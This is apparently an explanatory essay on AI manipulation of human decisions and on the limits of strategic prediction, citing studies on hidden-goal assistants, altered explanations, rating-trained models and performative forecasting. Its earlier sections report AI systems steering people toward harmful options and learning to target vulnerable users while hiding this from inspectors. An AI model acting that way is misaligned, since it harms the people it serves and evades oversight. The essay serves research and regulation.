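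Li and Yin trained a small network to predict people's final decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right 65% to 79% of the time across four tasks. They then kept the recommendations the same and changed the explanations so that the network predicted the decisions Li and Yin wanted.

In one experiment, researchers altered explanations to bias people's decisions, for example against women in a task about income and against Black defendants in a task about reoffending. Decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. In another experiment, researchers altered explanations to get people to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, and accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. In both experiments, participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than the genuine ones.

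A forecast that is wrong about one decision in four would be little help in predicting a particular person's choice. But it can still help someone who wants to shift a group's decisions, because small changes in probability add up over many people.

An AI can steer people without a purpose-built model of them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with an AI assistant. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants got a neutral assistant, some got one with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and others got one with the same kind of goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

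| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial decisions, to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional decisions, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional decisions, to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures, which is still a large gap.) The list of tactics made no significant difference to these choices, so a hidden goal was enough without it. Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to the manipulative assistants found them helpful. However, the participants had nothing at stake and might have been more careful with their own money.

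A larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using small real incentives. The model's hidden goal was to argue for one side of a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. In one condition the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only the goal. A control group read one-sided information cards.

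In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, and there was no significant difference between the two versions. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate a model's influence. The measure of influence also includes people whom the model convinced with good arguments.

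Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model of people in one country may therefore poorly predict how people elsewhere will respond.

### Detecting hidden steering

If people don't notice manipulation, someone else may have to look for it. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to audit systems that control people's rewards. They fitted recurrent networks with four units to behaviour in the two-square task and the self-control task. Networks this small let researchers work out where a person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening, such as one option never being rewarded.

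Under an adversarial schedule, this resting point moved from −0.24 to +1.11, from a slight preference one way to a clear preference the other way. An auditor could fit such a network to a user's records and check whether the resting point had moved outside its normal range. The auditor would need good data on that range, because people's preferences also shift for innocent reasons.

George and colleagues also found that a person's resting point before any manipulation had a correlation of −0.60 with how far the schedule later moved them, so it accounts for about 36% of the variation between people. A regulator could use this measurement to identify people who need protection, but it could also help a company find those who are easiest to steer.

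Another option is to warn people directly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that warns users of manipulation during a conversation, and tests it by measuring how much their beliefs shift.

### Does knowing a person better make influence stronger?

Results differ on whether using personal information makes AI-written messages more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to a person's demographics and politics were persuasive, but not significantly more so than untailored ones. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

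*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Without them, it was not significantly more persuasive than people. This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it seems, because a significant result and a non-significant one can differ only slightly.

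The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, covered nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. Personalisation had only a small effect on persuasion. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the amount of factual information in the models' replies mattered most. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate, and persuading people with false claims isn't honest.

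A simple calculation shows why personalisation may add so little. Suppose message A moves half of a population by 4 points and the other half by 2, and message B does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves people by 3 points on average. Perfect targeting would raise this to 4. If a model identifies the right group only 60% of the time, the average is

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2

Most of the persuasive effect comes from having a good message. How much targeting adds depends on how differently people respond and how well the model can tell them apart. The digital twins built from long personal records captured only about 4% of the variation between people, so models may not yet predict individuals well enough for targeting to add much.

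These studies compare averages, so we learn little from them about the people at greatest risk. If a tailored message moves 2% of people by 50 points and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is 1 point. A researcher could reasonably call that small, even though the effect on those few people would be very large. The political studies also mostly use a few facts collected in advance. The agent in the two-square task instead adjusted to what each person had just done, and a language model could do something similar in a long conversation.

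### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Carroll and colleagues warn that systems may learn to manipulate people if they are rewarded for approval, clicks or time spent. The danger grows when a system learns from long-term results, because gradually changing a person can then increase its reward. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

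Suppose an honest reply gets a good rating from 70% of all users, while a manipulative one gets a good rating from 90% of vulnerable users and 20% of the rest.

| Strategy | Share of good ratings |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 21.4% |
| Manipulative only with the vulnerable 2% | 70.4% |

Training for ratings favours the last strategy, although it raises the overall score by only 0.4 points. An inspector who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. The strategy doesn't require an explicit theory of people, because training teaches the model which signs of vulnerability predict a good rating, and those learned associations are themselves a model of people.

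Filtering out bad replies during training or adding safety training helped in some of these tests, but in others it backfired and made the manipulation subtler. The study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how often that happens in real products.

A related problem later appeared in a real product, GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Flattery isn't always manipulation, but Williams and Carroll had studied the same incentive. Gemini's manipulative tactics, which it used in 8.8% of replies without being instructed to, have a different explanation, because the researchers had given the model a hidden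 goal.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

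The Act's idea of manipulation is thus narrower than that of most philosophers. The seller who infers a buyer's limit breaks none of these rules by naming a price. A program that used news of plane crashes to sell a cheap insurance policy might be manipulative, but it would probably not cause enough harm to break them. An assistant that secretly steered people into ruinous investments would be much more likely to do so.

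The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was being negotiated, proposes that a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition would separate systematic manipulation from accidents without requiring a machine to think like a person. But researchers can't yet measure intent reliably, and a company could say it trained its model only to please users.

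Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests before a product's release should look for attempts at manipulation as well as harmful results, because attempts are easier to observe at that stage and because, in their view, undermining someone's reasoning is a harm even if the manipulation fails. They also point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society. If a program gets a million people to overpay by €2 each, together they lose €2 million.

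### Using a human model for someone's benefit

The methods that let a program exploit people can also help them. A negotiation assistant that has learned that its user tends to accept the first offer could suggest waiting. Carroll and colleagues note that a teaching system that chooses the order of maths exercises is useful only if it influences students. Whether such a program serves people depends on its objective, how open it is, and whether they have agreed to its influence.

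A good objective isn't enough to rule out manipulation. The altered explanations improved people's accuracy, but they misrepresented how the AI had reached its advice, and the participants couldn't tell. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation, even if the benefits might justify it. The trust-game agent trained for fairness had a better goal than the selfish one, but it aimed for equal earnings, which the investor might not have wanted.

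One test of openness is whether the influence would still work if it were explained to the person. The negotiation assistant can tell its user, "You usually accept too early", and the advice may work better as a result. If the agent in the two-square task had announced that it was timing the rewards to favour one square, people could have corrected for it. The test isn't perfect, because guilt and nagging can work on people who see exactly what is happening.

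Consent can make even a strong influence acceptable, such as when someone asks a recommender system to get them interested in mathematics. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask people how much time they want to spend on them next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The later answer is less reliable, since a system that has changed what people want may also have changed what they approve of. Platforms also have a conflict of interest if people want to spend less time on them.

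The investment game by Koster and colleagues comes close to meeting all three conditions, because people tried both the AI's rule and a rival rule before voting on them. But they consented as a group, so people who voted against the winning rule could have had to play under it.

In a negotiation, one side's consent to using an AI assistant doesn't cover the other side. The assistant can be open with its user while taking advantage of the biases of the person across the table. Cicero played Diplomacy, whose rules allow deception and whose players expect it, but people negotiating over wages or a ceasefire haven't agreed to be deceived. It matters to them whether the other side's assistant relies on open offers and sound arguments or exploits their mistakes, which it has learned to predict.

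## Why is prediction harder when people respond to it?

Prediction is harder when people respond to it because their response can make the forecast wrong. Opponents may try to be unpredictable, players who forecast each other's moves may keep invalidating each other's forecasts, and voters may change their minds after reading a poll. Economists have proved that each of these behaviors can make forecasts fail in principle, but the proofs depend on conditions that real people often don't meet. Other limits, such as missing information, apply even when nobody responds.

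### Opponents who gain from being unpredictable

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. If the other player shows heads with probability q, the matcher's average payoffs are

heads: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

tails: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

If the other player shows heads with a probability q above one half, the matcher should always show heads, but then the other player would do better with tails. The only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, is for both to choose heads at random half the time. If a player really does this, no model can predict their choices correctly more than half the time on average. The noise ceiling therefore equals the score for random guessing, and more data can't raise it.

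Equilibrium play can differ from 50:50. Suppose the matcher gets 3 points for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and nothing otherwise, while the other player gets 1 point for any mismatch. The matcher is indifferent between heads and tails when 3q = 1 − q, so the other player shows heads only 25% of the time. The matcher still shows heads half the time, because that keeps the other player indifferent. In equilibrium, a bigger prize therefore changes the behaviour of the player who doesn't receive it. With η = 1, the quantal response formula, which fits people better, has the matcher showing heads 66% of the time and the other player 42%.

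People also randomise imperfectly, so their choices are partly predictable. In games whose only equilibrium requires randomising, Erev and Roth's simple learning rule predicted play better than equilibrium did. If a player trying to look random switches between heads and tails 60% of the time, an opponent who notices wins about 60 rounds in 100. A player facing fair coin tosses would lose at least 60 of 100 rounds only about 3% of the time, so by then the loser has good reason to suspect a pattern and change it. A forecaster who knows nothing about other people's habits also needs about 100 rounds to find the pattern.

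In practice, people may be slow to react. In Shachat and Swarthout's experiment, people played much the same way whether or not they could exploit their opponent. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, people took longer than some language models to find simple patterns.

Being unpredictable helps only where interests conflict. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road want to be easy to predict. Negotiators are in between, since they want to hide their reservation value but want the other side to believe their promises.

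### Players who predict each other

A player's forecast affects that player's next move, which the opponent is also trying to forecast. Players can sometimes still learn to predict each other. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat a game endlessly, know their own payoffs and update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are compatible with what the others actually do, the players' forecasts become accurate in the long run and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs are compatible if each player gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability, however small, which economists call a grain of truth.

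That condition is hard to meet. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games, players with open-minded beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they wouldn't play. In one of Nachbar's examples, both players of matching pennies think the other will do one of three things: always show heads, always show tails, or toss a coin every time. They could learn to predict any of these. But the best response to such beliefs is to watch the other player's first move and then act on it, which is not one of the three strategies.

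Suppose both players give the three strategies equal probability, and both show heads in the first round. The matcher then thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other player always shows heads, and so sticks with heads. The other player draws the same conclusion about the matcher and switches to tails. When the matcher sees tails, tossing a coin is the only one of the three strategies that still fits. From then on, the matcher predicts a 50% chance of heads in every round, while the other player shows tails every time and wins.

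Adding "heads once, then always tails" to the list would solve this case, but the best response to the longer list would be even more complicated. Nachbar proved that this problem persists as long as the list is neutral. Roughly, a neutral list doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the players and their actions alike, and includes trivial variations of each strategy and a non-random version of each random one.

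Putting every possible strategy on the list doesn't help either, because no forecaster can learn to predict them all. For any forecasting rule, there is an opponent who shows tails whenever the rule gives heads a probability above one half, and heads otherwise. The rule's probability is then wrong by at least one half every time. Nachbar claims only that being open-minded doesn't guarantee success, not that players will probably fail to predict each other.

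Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion by making the players unsure of each other's payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, A and B play for snacks, and neither knows how much the other likes each one. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. A buys B a Coke if only A shows heads and some chips if only B does.

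If A is certain to show heads and B predicts this, B will show tails. If A predicts that, A will show tails too, and so on. Two good predictors therefore can't both be certain what to do, and at least one must be randomising. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same. If B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127, B's utilities u would have to satisfy

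0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake)

If B's tastes could fall anywhere within a range, the probability of an exact match is zero. B can't produce a match by adjusting the forecast either, because only a finite number of histories, and therefore forecasts, are possible at any point in the game. This simple argument assumes that players think only about the current round, but Foster and Young prove that the result also holds for players who plan ahead.

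| Result | What the players believe at the start | Other main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Lehrer | Something compatible with what the others really do | Players know their own payoffs, maximise them and update by Bayes' rule | Forecasts become accurate |
| Nachbar | The other player may use any strategy on a neutral list | No action is always at least as good as the others; players are impatient (not needed in matching pennies) | Nothing guarantees that players will both predict well and respond in the best way |
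| Foster and Young | Anything | Pure conflict in which equilibrium requires randomising; small private differences in payoffs; perfect rationality; learning only from observed actions | At least one player never learns to predict |

Later work found ways to avoid these results. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy on the list, and that they can do this in an important class of games that includes coordination games. According to *Almost-Rational Learning of Nash Equilibrium without Absolute Continuity*, players also converge to an equilibrium if they occasionally revise beliefs that perform badly. The matcher who kept losing to "always tails" would eventually stop believing that the other player was tossing a coin.

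Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, constructed a set of strategies that contains every strategy a computer could carry out, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the set. The construction relies on an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the set because some of its random strategies have no non-random version in the set, and Foster and Young's doesn't apply because payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers. A computer can approximate these strategies as closely as desired but can't determine how close it has come, so the solution works in principle but isn't yet practical.

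Human error also weakens the impossibility result. Suppose the matcher in ordinary matching pennies gets an extra 0.1 points for showing heads. A perfectly rational matcher who expects the other player to show heads 49% of the time will always show heads, which makes the matcher easy to exploit. Under the quantal response formula with η = 1, the same matcher shows heads 51% of the time and the other player 49%. If each player forecasts these odds for the other, both forecasts are right, though neither player can tell which side the other will show next.

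### Forecasts that people can read

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't influence events, from public ones, which may. All three asked whether a public forecast could take its own influence into account and still come true.

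Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast f of a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters like to back a winner, so that

actual support = 0.4 + 0.3f

Suppose a forecast of f produces support of 0.4 + 0.3f. A forecast of 50% then produces support of 55%, so it is wrong. A forecast comes true if f = 0.4 + 0.3f, which gives f = 0.4/0.7, or 57.1%.

Now suppose voters turn against a front-runner, so a candidate's support is 45% if the forecast is above 50% and 55% otherwise. No forecast comes true, because any forecast above 50% is too high and any forecast of 50% or lower is too low.

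Support changes smoothly with the forecast in the first case but jumps in the second. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and actual support up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The line for actual support starts on or above the diagonal at a forecast of 0% and ends on or below it at 100%, because support must be between 0% and 100%. A continuous line between those points has to touch the diagonal somewhere, but a line with a jump can pass from one side to the other without touching it.

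Support in a real electorate probably changes gradually, since different voters react at different forecast levels. Suppose support falls steadily from 55% to 45% as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%. A forecast of 50% then comes true. But a forecast of 50.2%, only 0.2 points higher, lowers support to 49%, a change five times as large. The pollster may therefore be unable to find the correct forecast, even though one exists.

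In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, a forecaster must know both how people will respond to a forecast and how far they will believe it, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Suppose half the voters in the 57.1% example ignore the poll and behave as though it had shown 50%. Support is then 0.475 + 0.15f, so the correct forecast is 55.9%. In more realistic models of a whole economy, there may be no correct public forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

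When people respond to a forecast, sometimes any of several forecasts would be correct if published. Suppose depositors withdraw their money when they expect a bank to fail, so that publishing a failure probability of f makes the actual probability f²(3 − 2f). Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would each be correct if published. Publishing 0% ensures that the bank survives, 100% ensures that it fails, and 50% gives it an even chance, so the forecaster's choice among correct forecasts affects what happens to the bank.

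It is less clear how strongly voters respond to polls. In *Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns*, Bartels found in 1980 survey data that people's expectations about who would win a nomination affected which candidate they preferred. People also tended to expect the candidate they preferred to win, so a simple correlation between expectations and preferences would exaggerate this bandwagon effect. Other voters move towards the candidate who is behind. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that the literature disagrees about how strong both effects are. If they are weak or cancel out, a pollster who ignores them loses little accuracy.

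### Models that change their own data

The same problem arises when a company uses a model's predictions to make decisions and then trains the next version on the results. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and it fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a general mathematical form, in which the data depend on which model is in use rather than coming from a fixed source, as they do in ordinary machine learning.

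A model is performatively stable if no other model would better predict the data that its use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. In the bank example, a forecast of 50% is stable because half of such banks fail, and no other number would fit those results better. It isn't optimal, because a forecast of 0% or 100% would be right every time.

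Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can predict well. It can learn how people behave now, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. High accuracy alone doesn't show which happened. If a video service predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it, so the prediction looks more accurate than it would have if the service hadn't promoted the video.

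Retraining leads to a stable model if people's response is weak enough. In the election example with a correct forecast of 57.1%, a pollster who starts at 50% and uses each result as the next forecast would publish 55%, 56.5% and then just under 57%. Each error is 30% as large as the one before. In the example where voters turn sharply against a front-runner, the same method goes from 50.2% to 49%, then alternates between 55% and 45%.

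Other methods need weaker assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that learning algorithms reach stability if, over time, their average performance becomes as good as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who can randomise can always find forecasts that are right on average, even if the response jumps. A pollster facing the voters for whom no single forecast comes true could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50% or 50.1%. Support would be 55% half the time and 45% the other half, so the average forecast would almost match the average result, but each forecast would miss by about 5 points. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can pass strict tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

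Retraining can also make the recommended price switch back and forth for the seller who infers a buyer's limit from an opening offer. Once enough buyers with a limit of 100 have learned to open with 70, a retrained model will recommend asking for 100 instead of 80. Those buyers then gain nothing by opening with 70, and if they return to their old opening offers, the model will recommend 80 again. The seller is indifferent between the two prices only when 90% of buyers with the higher limit open with 70.

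People can also respond to a change of policy, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 in what is now called the Lucas critique. Suppose records show that 20% of unions refuse a pay rise of 3%. The government then introduces arbitration, which usually awards 4%. Refusing is now more attractive, so 20% is no longer a good forecast, even though nobody published it. Similarly, records of how people responded to a negotiator's old strategy may not predict how they will respond to a new one. A model of what the unions want and expect could adapt to the change, but their past choices may not reveal what they want.

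### Missing information, chance and rare events

Some outcomes are hard to predict even when nobody reacts to the forecast. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes a challenge in which 160 teams tried to predict six life outcomes using data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed a large group of children since birth. The best forecasts were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

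The size of the errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the method they used, so better algorithms would probably not have helped much with the same data. The result doesn't show how much of the remaining error was due to chance and how much to facts missing from the data. For example, a child's school results might depend on meeting a good teacher, which an interview could record only after it happened.

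Research from 2025 and 2026 on other kinds of choice shows that models can exceed such limits, mostly when they get useful new information or calculate something they didn't before. Adding search improved forecasts for elite chess players after larger networks had almost stopped helping, and models predicted a person's answers to a personality questionnaire better when they had that person's other answers. But the long personal records used to build the digital twins added very little. None of these studies tested life outcomes, so they don't show how much more accurate predictions would be in a new version of the family challenge.

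Rare events create a further problem, which matters most in politics. Suppose 2% of international crises lead to war, and a model warns of 90% of the wars but gives a false alarm in 10% of the other crises. In 1,000 crises, it would give 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of its warnings would be right. Checking such a model is also slow, because it would take roughly 200 comparable crises to tell whether the true risk was 2% or 4%, and by then the weapons, alliances and leaders would have changed.

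### Is strategic prediction hopeless?

These limits rule out certain kinds of forecast in certain situations, but not useful prediction in general. Someone who can't predict the next coin in matching pennies can still give the right probability of heads. In the version where matching on heads pays more, the matcher's opponent shows heads 25% of the time at equilibrium. A forecast of 25% has an average log loss of 0.56 nats, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. Odds like these can be enough for a negotiator to decide whether to make an offer.

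Forecasts for groups can be accurate even when forecasts for individuals are not. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin, the share of heads will be within about 3 percentage points of one half 95% of the time. Foster and Young note that their result limits what players can predict about each other, while an outside observer may still see regular patterns in average behaviour. Nachbar describes games in which players who assume that their opponents never change strategy go round in cycles that they miss but an outside analyst can easily see. However, averaging removes only errors that are independent of one another. If a poll moves many voters in the same direction, the group forecast will be wrong too.

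People can't react directly to a private forecast, but they can still react to what the forecaster does. A seller's asking price reveals something about what the seller expects, and a buyer who returns next month can use that information. Private forecasts are therefore more reliable in a single encounter than when the same people meet repeatedly. They are also less private if both sides have access to the same model, because each can run it to see what the other is likely to expect.
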